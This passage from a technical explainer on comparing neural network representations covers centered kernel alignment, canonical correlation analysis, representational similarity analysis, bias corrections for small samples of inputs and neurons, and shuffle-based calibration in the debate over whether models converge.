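| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Labels |
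|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.492 | 0.174 |
| Layer 2 | 0.333 | 0.492 | 1 | 0.943 |

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the same patterns are strong in two layers, which doesn't show whether the layers do the same thing. Layers 0 and 1 look almost identical under CKA, although a linear model can read the label only from layer 1. A linear model can read exactly the same things from layers 1 and 2, yet CKA shows them as quite different.

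### Which differences should count?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by one constant should not change a similarity score, but that other linear maps should.

Ignoring rotations removes arbitrary differences such as the order of the neurons. Rotating the inputs to a linear model also doesn't change how gradient descent proceeds. In a network whose random starting weights favor no direction, training on rotated activations doesn't change the probability of each outcome. Multiplying every activation by one constant only changes the units.

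A general invertible linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, as the step from layer 1 to layer 2 does. Every such map is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation. A score that doesn't change under rotations, reflections or rescaling of individual neurons therefore doesn't change under any invertible linear map, including one that stretches directions other than the axes.

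Suppose a similarity score s satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible matrix A. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score can't distinguish between representations when layers are wide enough. Let X and Y be any two representations of n inputs, each with p neurons, where p is at least n. If both have rank n, meaning that no input's activations are a weighted sum of the other inputs' activations, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

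The proof takes three steps:

1. The n rows of X are independent vectors in p dimensions. Add p − n further rows to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same to turn Y into Y′.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and it sends each row of X to the matching row of Y, so XA = Y.
3. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

A trained layer and a table of random numbers would get the same score. Centering lowers the threshold by one, because centered activations have a rank of at most n − 1. Layers 1 and 2 of the example reach this threshold because they have a rank of 3 on four inputs. The problem also arises in practice, since some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has images.

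The other argument is that scale affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along strong directions, as the first section explained, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns next. Kornblith and colleagues point to the popularity of batch normalization, which rescales each neuron during training and would be pointless if scale had no effect. They also note that methods for transferring one image's style to another match distances between activations, and these distances depend mostly on the strong directions. A score that ignores scale can't distinguish two networks that agree only on their strong directions from two that agree only on their weak ones.

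Mutual information is unchanged by any invertible map, even a nonlinear one. Kornblith and colleagues reject it for comparing layers because, in a network where each layer is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so every pair of layers would get the same score.

### Can the next layer undo the difference?

The main objection is that stretching a layer's representation need not change what a trained network computes. Suppose the next layer computes f(XW + b), with weights W, constants b and a nonlinear function f. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged. Layers 1 and 2 of the example could therefore belong to two networks that produce the same output for every input, yet their CKA is only 0.492. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity score should ignore invertible linear maps for this reason.

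Copying neurons has a similar effect. If layer 1 contained 16 copies of its weak third neuron, its Gram matrix would equal layer 2's, because 16 × ¼ = 4. The next layer could compensate by dividing its weight on each copy by 16. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows formally that scaling and duplicating features changes how much each feature counts in linear CKA, so two representations that differ only in these ways can score below 1. Removing these differences before the comparison brings the score back to 1.

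Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge that the next layer can undo a linear map. They respond with arguments about what can be measured with limited data and how networks learn, but neither argument shows that a feature's strength matters after training. CKA is suitable for identifying which features training made prominent, but identifying what could be extracted by a later layer requires a measure unaffected by feature strength and many more inputs than neurons.

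### CKA and CCA as sums over eigenvectors

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the best-known measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps. It finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each layer such that the two sums are as correlated as possible, then repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Kornblith and colleagues average the squared correlations to get one score.

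Both measures can be written in terms of the eigenvectors of the two centered Gram matrices. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues for one layer, and u′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ those for the other. Then

CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀu′ⱼ)² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ(uᵢᵀu′ⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼλ′ⱼ²)

where p₁ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer, and the CCA formula assumes that no neuron is a weighted sum of the others. Both formulas measure how well each pattern in one layer lines up with each pattern in the other. CCA counts all pairs equally, as Montavon's overlap does for the first d components, while CKA weights each pair by the strengths of the two patterns.

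In the four-input example, CCA gives a score of 1 to all three pairs of layers, because layers 1 and 2 contain the same patterns and everything in layer 0 is also in the other two. When each layer is compared with the labels, CCA gives 0 for layer 0 and 1 for layers 1 and 2, which matches what a linear probe would find. CKA with the labels rises from layer to layer as the label becomes more prominent. Neither measure shows the difference between layers 0 and 1 when they are compared directly. The new pattern in layer 1 is too weak to show up in CKA, and CCA averages only over the directions of the narrower layer.

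A penalty on large weights connects CCA and CKA. Adding the penalty κ to CCA multiplies each pattern's contribution by λ/(λ + κ), the same fraction that appeared in kernel ridge regression. With κ = 0, every pattern counts fully and the result is CCA. As κ grows, the fraction becomes proportional to λ, and after normalization the result approaches CKA. An intermediate κ would give a measure between the two, but Kornblith and colleagues advise against it for exploratory work because it requires choosing a value for κ.

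*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) relates measures such as CKA and CCA to decoding, the task of reading a property from activations. A short calculation shows the link for CKA. Let z be a list of random target values, one for each input. A linear model with a heavy penalty predicts values proportional to Kz from one layer and Lz from the other, where K and L are the centered Gram matrices. Averaged over many random lists z, the inner product of the two predictions is tr(KL), the numerator of CKA. Two layers with high CKA therefore support similar predictions on a typical random task, but they can still differ completely on a particular task, as layers 0 and 1 do on the label.

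### When one direction dominates

When one pattern in each layer is much stronger than the rest, the CKA score depends almost entirely on how closely those two patterns agree. If λ₁ and λ′₁ far exceed all other eigenvalues, the numerator is close to λ₁λ′₁(u₁ᵀu′₁)² and the denominator is close to λ₁λ′₁, so the score is about (u₁ᵀu′₁)².

The dominant pattern doesn't need to account for most of the variance. For example, if two layers each have one pattern with eigenvalue 100 and a hundred patterns with eigenvalue 1, the dominant pattern accounts for half of the variance in each layer.

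| | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong pattern agrees | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Only the hundred weak patterns agree | 0.01 | 0.99 |

CKA squares the eigenvalues, so the strong pattern gets a weight of 10,000 and the weak patterns get a combined weight of 100. The two measures give opposite results for the same activations.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith observed this effect in trained image networks in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). In very deep or wide networks, long runs of layers had high CKA with one another because they shared a dominant first component, even though each layer applied a nonlinear transformation to its input. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced such components to a few inputs that produced far larger activations than the rest. A CKA score computed over a whole data set can therefore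 reflect how two layers represent a few unusual images.

Kornblith and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern when they compared two networks trained from different starting weights. They multiplied the eigenvectors of one network's Gram matrix by the Gram matrix of the other. The two matrices had similar effects only on the strongest eigenvectors, which were far fewer than the dimensions of each layer. In the layer just before the output, there were about ten, the same as the number of classes.

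### Matching the layers of different networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, starting each from different random weights. For each layer in one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. A good measure should pick the layer in the same position. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would be right about 11 percent of the time.

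They repeated the test with ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. The part of each network that reads the English sentence has 12 sublayers. Each sublayer normalizes the activations, multiplies each neuron by a learned scale, applies either attention (which combines information from different words) or a small feed-forward network, and then adds the result to the sublayer's input. The table gives the percentage of layers that each measure matched correctly, with Transformer activations recorded after each of these four operations.

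| Measure | Convolutional | Transformer: normalized | Scaled | Attention or feed-forward | Added to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
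| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

SVCCA drops the weakest principal components before running CCA, and projection-weighted CCA weights correlations by how much of a layer's activity they account for. Linear regression predicts one layer from the other. The bandwidths are fractions of the median distance between inputs.

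On the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always matched layers correctly, while CCA did no better than guessing and its best variant did only slightly better. CKA's accuracy depended on normalization. Without it, linear CKA reduces to HSIC with a linear kernel, which matched only 22.2 percent of layers, probably because it gives higher scores to layers with larger activations.

The Transformer results are much less clear-cut. Every measure did better than chance, and standard CCA outperformed linear CKA at three of the four positions. CCA probably benefited from the amount of data, since Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 words and word fragments, far more than a sublayer has neurons. The exception was the position after scaling, where linear CKA improved from 78.6 to 95.6 percent. CCA must give the same result before and after this step because it ignores the scale of each neuron.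 The learned scales therefore help to identify the sublayer, which supports the view that strength carries information.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement for a similarity measure. The test assumes that layers in the same position in different training runs should be the most alike, and a measure can pass it by tracking a few strong patterns that differ from layer to layer. CKA's success on the convolutional networks shows that those patterns are consistent between runs, but not that the rest of each layer is similar.

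### Linear or Gaussian kernel?

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that the choice of kernel determines which changes to a layer don't affect the score. A Gaussian kernel with a small bandwidth barely distinguishes one large distance from another, so the score depends more on which inputs are close neighbors than it would with a linear kernel.

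Gaussian and linear CKA give nearly the same score when the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth, σ, is large. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves this for any pair of representations. When σ is large, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) is close to 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/2σ². Centering removes the constant 1 and the squared lengths of x and x′ in the squared distance, which leaves only the inner product of x and x′ divided by σ². The centered Gaussian Gram matrix is therefore approximately the centered linear one divided by σ², and CKA ignores scale. The difference between the two scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ².

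The four-input example follows this rule. The table gives Gaussian CKA between layers 0 and 2, with σ measured in units of each layer's median distance.

| σ | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| Linear kernel | 0.33 |

From σ = 1 onward, each doubling of the bandwidth cuts the gap between the Gaussian and linear scores to about a quarter. If no two inputs coincide, a very short bandwidth turns every Gram matrix into the identity matrix, so any two layers would score 1. This may be why the shortest bandwidth did worst among the Gaussian kernels in the matching test.

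How large the bandwidth σ must be for the Gaussian score to be close to the linear one depends on the data. Alvarez defines the eccentricity ρ as the largest distance between two inputs in a layer divided by the median distance, and uses the larger of the two layers' values. If σ is at least half of ρ, the gap between the Gaussian and linear scores is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)². He trained small networks on 12 data sets and found noticeable differences almost only when σ was smaller than ρ, so he recommends choosing σ below ρ to capture nonlinear structure. This threshold is approximate. In the four-input example, ρ is 1.41 for layers 0 and 2, but the Gaussian score is still 0.05 above the linear one at σ = 2.

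A short bandwidth doesn't always make the Gaussian score differ much from the linear one. At a quarter of the median distance or less, the Gaussian score differed from the linear score by more than 20 percent on several of the classification data sets, and by more than 70 percent on one. On most of the regression data sets, the two scores stayed close at every bandwidth. Eccentricity also tends to fall toward 1 in wide layers, where distances between inputs become more uniform, so the range of useful bandwidths narrows.

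These results help explain why Kornblith and colleagues saw little difference between kernels in most experiments. Their Transformer results are an exception. After the final operation in each sublayer, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.4 matched 98.1 percent of sublayers, while the linear kernel matched 73.6 percent. Linear CKA is a reasonable default because it takes little compute and has no bandwidth to set, but it isn't always a good substitute for the Gaussian version.

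The same limit applies to the error curves in the previous section. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) proves that centered kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel approaches ordinary PCA as the bandwidth grows. A Gaussian kernel can therefore draw curved boundaries with a few components only if the bandwidth stays moderate.

### The link to representational similarity analysis

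Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares tables of distances, while CKA compares tables of similarities. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that the two methods are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centering step.

The argument takes only a few lines. The squared distance between inputs i and j in a kernel's feature space is

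Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The term Kᵢᵢ is constant along each row and Kⱼⱼ along each column, so centering the rows and columns removes both. This leaves HDH = −2HKH. The factor of −2 appears in both layers' tables and cancels in the cosine. CKA therefore equals RSA when RSA uses squared distances, centers the tables and compares them by cosine.

With a linear kernel, the distances are ordinary squared distances between activations. With a Gaussian kernel, they are 2 − 2k(x, x′), which rises with the distance between activations and then levels off. Williams (2025) notes in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that the Gaussian case closely resembles topological RSA, a recent variant that preserves small distances and flattens large ones.

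The usual form of RSA can still give a different answer because it skips this centering. In the four-input example, squared distances in layer 0 are 8 for inputs with the same label and 4 for inputs with different labels. With the labels themselves as the representation, the squared distances are 0 and 4. The cosine between the two uncentered tables is 0.58, although linear CKA is 0. The ordinary correlation over the six pairs of inputs is −1, because the pairs that are farther apart in layer 0 are exactly the pairs that share a label. Williams shows that this isn't specific to one data set. For three points in a plane, the uncentered cosine never falls below about one third, however different the two representations are.

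Williams leaves open whether researchers should always center their distance tables, and his proof doesn't cover versions of RSA that compare ranks. Where CKA and RSA are equivalent, statistical results for one apply to the other, including Cortes and colleagues' bounds on how many inputs are needed to estimate CKA accurately.

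## How many inputs and neurons does a trustworthy comparison need?

Two layers that have nothing in common can have a CKA score close to 1 when the layers are wide and the inputs are few. A score computed from n inputs only estimates the score that unlimited inputs would give, and the ordinary formula can greatly overestimate it under these conditions.

### Comparing an input with itself

With unlimited inputs, HSIC averages the product of the two layers' centered similarities over pairs of different inputs. With n inputs, the ordinary estimate averages over all n² entries of the Gram matrices, including the n diagonal entries that compare an input with itself. An input's similarity to itself is its squared length, which is always positive and usually much larger than its similarity to any other input. The diagonal therefore raises the estimate whether or not the two layers are related. Chun,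 Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

To see how large the problem is, suppose X and Y are two layers of random numbers, each with n inputs and p neurons, where every activation is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Let K and L be their Gram matrices, without centering for now. A diagonal entry of K is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of independent draws, so it averages 0 and has variance p.

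- **Numerator of CKA, tr(KL).** The n diagonal entries contribute about p² each. The off-diagonal entries of K and L are unrelated, so their products average 0. The total is about np².
- **Denominator, ‖K‖·‖L‖.** The diagonal again contributes about np². The off-diagonal entries now multiply themselves, and there are about n² of them with an average square of p. The total is about np² + n²p.

The ratio of these expected values is p/(p + n), with or without the centering step. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the diagonal contributes 100 million to both the numerator and the denominator, while the off-diagonal entries add about 10 million to the denominator. The score is therefore about 0.91, even though the layers share no structure. Lowering it to 0.05 would take 19,000 inputs.

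### Layers of different width

For unrelated Gaussian layers with p and q neurons, the expected score is about

1 / √((1 + n/p)(1 + n/q))

The table gives this value for 1,000 inputs when one layer has 1,000 neurons.

| Neurons in the other layer | CKA with no shared structure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 |

A researcher comparing one layer with each of these three would conclude that it most resembles the widest. In a network whose layers widen with depth, the same error could look like a gradual change in what the network represents.

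Trained layers are rarely this extreme, because most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. The participation ratio γ measures how many directions a layer uses. It is the square of the sum of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. γ equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues when they are all the same size, and is close to 1 when one dominates.

This gives a simple way to find the chance level for any two layers. Suppose we shuffle the inputs of one layer, so that row 1 of X no longer corresponds to row 1 of Y. Shuffling doesn't change the denominator of CKA, and the numerator averages tr(K)·tr(L)/(n − 1) over all possible shuffles, where K and L are now the centered Gram matrices. The average score is therefore

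√(γ₁γ₂) / (n − 1)

Two layers with γ = 50 would score about 0.05 by chance on 1,000 inputs, however many neurons they have. In the four-input example, γ is 2 for layer 0 and about 2.45 for layer 1, so the two layers would score 0.74 by chance, which makes their actual score of 0.985 look much less impressive.

### Removing the self-comparisons

Le Song and coworkers published a corrected estimate of HSIC in 2012. It sets the diagonals of the uncentered Gram matrices to zero, which gives K̃ and L̃, and then computes

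HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where 1 is a column of n ones. The first term compares the two layers over pairs of different inputs. The other two do the work of centering, and the formula as a whole never uses the same input twice in one product. Averaged over many samples of inputs, HSICᵤ equals the true value. Corrected CKA uses it in place of HSIC in the numerator and in both parts of the denominator. The result can be slightly negative for unrelated layers, because chance errors now fall on both sides of zero.

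A small sample can remain uninformative even after the bias is corrected. In the four-input example, the correction preserves only whether same-label inputs are more or less similar than different-label inputs. Same-label inputs are less similar in layers 0 and 1 and more similar in layer 2, so corrected CKA is exactly 1 between layers 0 and 1, and exactly −1 between layer 2 and either of the others.

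In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested the correction on random matrices and brain data. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with others that had 10 to 250,000 neurons. The formula above predicts that ordinary CKA will rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, but corrected CKA stayed at zero.

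For the brain data, Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings from people looking at photographs. Three people had viewed 720 of the photographs in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow. Others had viewed 1,854 during MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Murphy and colleagues ran every comparison once with the correct pairing of photographs and brain responses, once with the pairing shuffled, and once with random numbers in place of the brain data.

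Ordinary CKA rose through the layers of both networks even when the pairing was shuffled. The correct pairing scored only slightly higher for fMRI and no higher for MEG. Corrected CKA was zero for random and shuffled data. It was positive only for correctly paired fMRI data, where early visual areas matched early layers best and later areas matched later layers. These positive scores were small, so the evidence of a match was much weaker than the ordinary scores had suggested.

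### When the neurons are also a sample

Brain recordings cover a tiny fraction of the cells in an area. Chun and colleagues show that this introduces an error in the opposite direction, which the correction for inputs doesn't remove.

Linear HSIC sums squared covariances over pairs of neurons, and in the numerator of CKA the two neurons come from separate populations. The denominator pairs each population with itself, so it includes the covariance of each neuron with itself, which is its variance. These extra terms make the denominator too large and the score too low. If a researcher records p neurons from one population and q from the other, the input-corrected score is approximately the true CKA multiplied by

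1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/p)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. For two perfectly matched populations that use 300 directions each, recording 200 neurons from each would give a score of about 0.40 instead of 1.

The remedy is to leave out pairs that match a neuron with itself. To estimate a population's HSIC with itself, the method of Chun and colleagues in effect averages HSICᵤ over every pair of different neurons. The numerator needs no change when the two sets of neurons are separate samples.

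Chun and colleagues tested this on recordings from two monkeys, each with about 1,000 electrodes across the visual areas V1, V4 and IT. They first split the electrodes in one area of one animal into two groups. Both groups sample the same population, so the true score is 1. The ordinary and input-corrected scores were well below 1 and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the neuron-corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

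The neuron-corrected score between the two monkeys was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. Relative to these scores, networks did about equally well in all three areas. Their late layers matched IT less well than their early layers matched V1, but the monkeys' IT areas also matched each other less well than their V1 areas did, by a similar factor.

These results also correct a conclusion of Murphy and colleagues, who took the zero scores for random matrices as evidence that corrected CKA no longer depends on the number of neurons. Chun and colleagues point out that this holds only when the true score is zero, which stays zero whatever factor multiplies it.

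Someone who treats the recorded neurons as a sample from a larger population needs to correct for both inputs and neurons. If they record every neuron in two trained layers and want to compare only those layers, no neurons are missing, so the correction for inputs is enough.

This choice matters a great deal for the random Gaussian layers. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that if each layer is a sample from an unlimited population of such neurons, every pair of the given inputs is equally dissimilar in both populations. The two populations then have identical Gram matrices for those inputs, so on this view the true score is 1 and the score of 0.91 is too low.

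### Averaging over small batches

A Gram matrix for 50,000 inputs has 2.5 billion entries, and storing all the activations of a large network takes even more memory. Researchers can avoid storing either by processing the inputs in small batches and combining the results.

The order of the steps matters. Averaging the ordinary CKA scores of many batches keeps the bias of a single batch. Random layers with 1,000 neurons would score 0.91 on every batch of 100 inputs, and the average over 100 batches would still be 0.91, although ordinary CKA on all 10,000 inputs at once would be only 0.09. The better method takes three steps:

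1. For each batch, compute HSICᵤ between the two layers and of each layer with itself.
2. Average each of the three quantities over all batches.
3. Compute CKA once, from the three averages.

Each HSICᵤ value is correct on average at any batch size, so averaging over more batches brings the result closer to the true value. The final ratio still has a small bias, because dividing and taking square roots don't preserve averages. Chun and colleagues show that this bias is inversely proportional to the number of independent estimates.

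Small batches reduce precision because the method never compares inputs from different batches. With 10,000 inputs in batches of 100, it uses only about 1 percent of the available pairs. Larger batches are therefore better if they fit in memory.

### A distance with an unbiased estimate

Xiong and colleagues avoid the ratio altogether. Their centered kernel distance (CKD) measures the distance between two centered kernels, where CKA measures the angle. Its square is

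CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L)

with each Gram matrix divided by its layer's number of neurons. The quantity itself isn't new. Harvey and colleagues had studied it under another name and shown that it equals the average difference between the signals that linear models decode from the two layers over random tasks.

CKD² only adds and subtracts HSIC terms. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, unbiased estimates of each term combine into an unbiased estimate of CKD². Xiong and colleagues estimate the first two terms with the version of HSIC that corrects for both inputs and neurons, and the last term with HSICᵤ, which corrects only for inputs.

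They also prove that no unbiased estimate of CKA can exist when neurons are sampled. Suppose there are two possible response patterns, which are uncorrelated. Every neuron in the first population has pattern A. In the second, a share r of the neurons has pattern A and the rest have pattern B. The true CKA is then

r / √(r² + (1 − r)²)

A researcher who samples N neurons from the second population can learn about r only by counting how many have pattern A. The probability of each possible count is a polynomial in r, so any estimation method's average result is also a polynomial in r. The true CKA isn't a polynomial in r, so the two can't be equal over any range of r. Better methods can shrink the bias, but none can eliminate it in every case.

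An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single experiment, so its variance matters too. For n inputs and samples of p and q neurons, let ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q. Xiong and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate is at most

C·(CKD²·ε + ε²)

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The first term vanishes when the two representations are identical, so the estimate becomes more precise as they become more alike.

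Under this bound, increasing only the number of inputs is inefficient. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each population, ε is 0.03. Using 10,000 inputs lowers it only to 0.0201, while doubling the inputs and neurons to 200 each lowers it to 0.015. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal, unless one is much harder to collect. They didn't try to find the smallest possible C, so the bound is useful for designing an experiment but not for calculating its error bars.

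The dimension of the input space doesn't appear in ε. This is unusual, because many statistical problems become much harder as that dimension grows. For example, suppose we want to estimate a single neuron's response to every possible image, under standard smoothness assumptions. Halving the squared error would take about four times as many images if they varied in two dimensions and 64 times as many if they varied in ten. Estimating CKD takes only an average over pairs of inputs, so it doesn't require learning each neuron's response to every input.

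Xiong and colleagues checked these predictions on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and on recordings from two monkeys. In the trained networks, the error fell at the predicted rate, and in much the same way for ImageNet images and images from a different source. The pattern was also similar in V1, V4 and IT. They then ranked the similarities among four networks and six sets of brain recordings. The ranking from 100 images and 100 neurons was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, rankings from roughly ten times as many images or neurons, but not both.

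CKA's variance followed no such regular pattern, and its rankings were less accurate than CKD's, especially with small samples. But CKD depends on the overall scale of the activations, which is a drawback for comparing layers. Doubling every activation in one of two identical layers leaves CKA at 1 but raises CKD from zero to three times the length of the original centered kernel. Xiong and colleagues don't present CKD as a general replacement for CKA.

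### Shuffled data and the claim that models converge

Only some similarity measures have corrected estimators. A more general remedy is to compare a score with the scores the same analysis gives on shuffled data. This calibration is now central to a debate over whether AI models are becoming more alike.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence includes comparisons of vision models given images with language models given the captions. The similarities between items matched more closely across the two kinds of input when the models were larger.

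Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways size alone could produce this trend. Larger models tend to have wider layers, which raises their chance score. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two models with four layers each give 16 opportunities for a high score, while two with 32 layers each give 1,024.

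Their calibration has four steps:

1. Compute the statistic to be reported, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times, for instance 200.
3. Pool the real and shuffled results and find a threshold τ near the top 5 percent.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real result, or 0 if s is below τ.

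If τ is 0.91, a score of 0.92 becomes 0.11 and a perfect score stays 1. Step 2 has to include the search over layers. In simulations with unrelated models, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still gave inflated scores.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. They compared CKA, a global measure, with mutual nearest neighbors, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbors that two models have in common. By chance, two models would share about 1 percent of these neighbors (10/1,023), regardless of layer width. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability.

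| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend toward global similarity largely disappears, but that models do converge on which inputs are neighbors. Gaussian CKA with a small bandwidth showed no agreement after calibration, so the models don't seem to converge on how far apart those neighbors are.

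Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the global half of this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a real trend. Layers that use many directions tend to produce the highest shuffled score, but they may not be the layers where the two models agree most. These layers can therefore raise the threshold for a larger model even when they have nothing to do with its real score. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of each model taken separately. When they fixed the comparison at a middle or final layer, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

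*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) challenges the claim that convergence is only local. It reports that models converge in their minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs, and treats this as evidence of shared global structure. But every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbor links made up about 88 percent of the tree links shared by vision and language models, so the result mostly repeats the finding that models agree on which inputs are neighbors.

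The evidence that agreement on neighbors grows with scale is therefore stronger than the evidence that global similarity does. Wu and Khosla (2026) note in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* that models can agree strongly on global structure without that agreement growing as they become more capable.

### A procedure for comparing two layers

1. **Choose what to generalize to.** If the analysis covers every neuron of interest, correct only for inputs. If the neurons are a sample, correct for neurons as well.
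2. **Check the number of inputs.** Compute √(γ₁γ₂)/(n − 1) from the centered Gram matrices. If this chance level is large compared with the differences of interest, collect more inputs.
3. **Compute corrected CKA.** Use HSICᵤ throughout. If the data don't fit in memory, average the HSICᵤ values over batches before taking the ratio.
4. **Shuffle and repeat.** Break the pairing between the two layers' inputs and rerun the whole analysis, including any averaging or search over layers. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, used this control with corrected CKA and found that averaging activations over a generated text can affect the score even for unrelated data. If inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffle must preserve the groups.
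5. **Report fixed layers too.** Alongside the highest score over all layers, give the scores for layers chosen in advance, such as the middle and last.
6. **Test stability.** Repeat the analysis on random halves of the inputs and, if the neurons are a sample, on random halves of the neurons. A score that changes noticeably needs more data. For nearest neighbors, halve the number of neighbors along with the inputs, because the same number of neighbors reaches farther in a smaller set.

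## What do layer-by-layer comparisons show in image networks?

A CKA score compares two layers, but a network with 60 layers has 1,770 pairs. Researchers display all the scores in a similarity map, a grid in which brighter cells mean higher scores. Kornblith and colleagues drew such maps for small convolutional networks in 2019. Others have since drawn them for much larger networks, for vision transformers, and for single layers at different points in training.

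### How to read a similarity map

Both axes of the map list the layers from input to output, and the cell in row i and column j holds the CKA score for layers i and j. Diagonal cells equal 1 because they compare each layer with itself. CKA gives the same score in either order, so the map is symmetric across the diagonal.

If every layer changes the representation a little, the scores are high next to the diagonal and fall with distance from it. The faster they fall, the more each layer changes the representation. A bright square on the diagonal, called a block, means all layers in that range resemble one another. A sharp edge between two blocks marks a layer where the representation changes abruptly. Some maps show a grid of alternating bright and dark lines, which means a layer resembles more distant layers of its own kind more closely than it resembles its immediate neighbors.

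A map can also compare two networks, with one on each axis. The diagonal isn't automatically bright in this case, because no cell compares a layer with itself. A bright band shows which layers correspond. If layer 20 of one network is most similar to layer 10 of the other, the second network reaches that representation in half as many layers.

### Repeating the layers of a network

Kornblith and colleagues used a map of the similarity between layers to detect when a network has too many layers. They took a 10-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and made deeper versions by repeating its layers two, four and eight times.

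| Repeats | Layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 93.9% |
| 2 | 18 | 94.8% |
| 4 | 34 | 93.7% |
| 8 | 66 | 91.3% |

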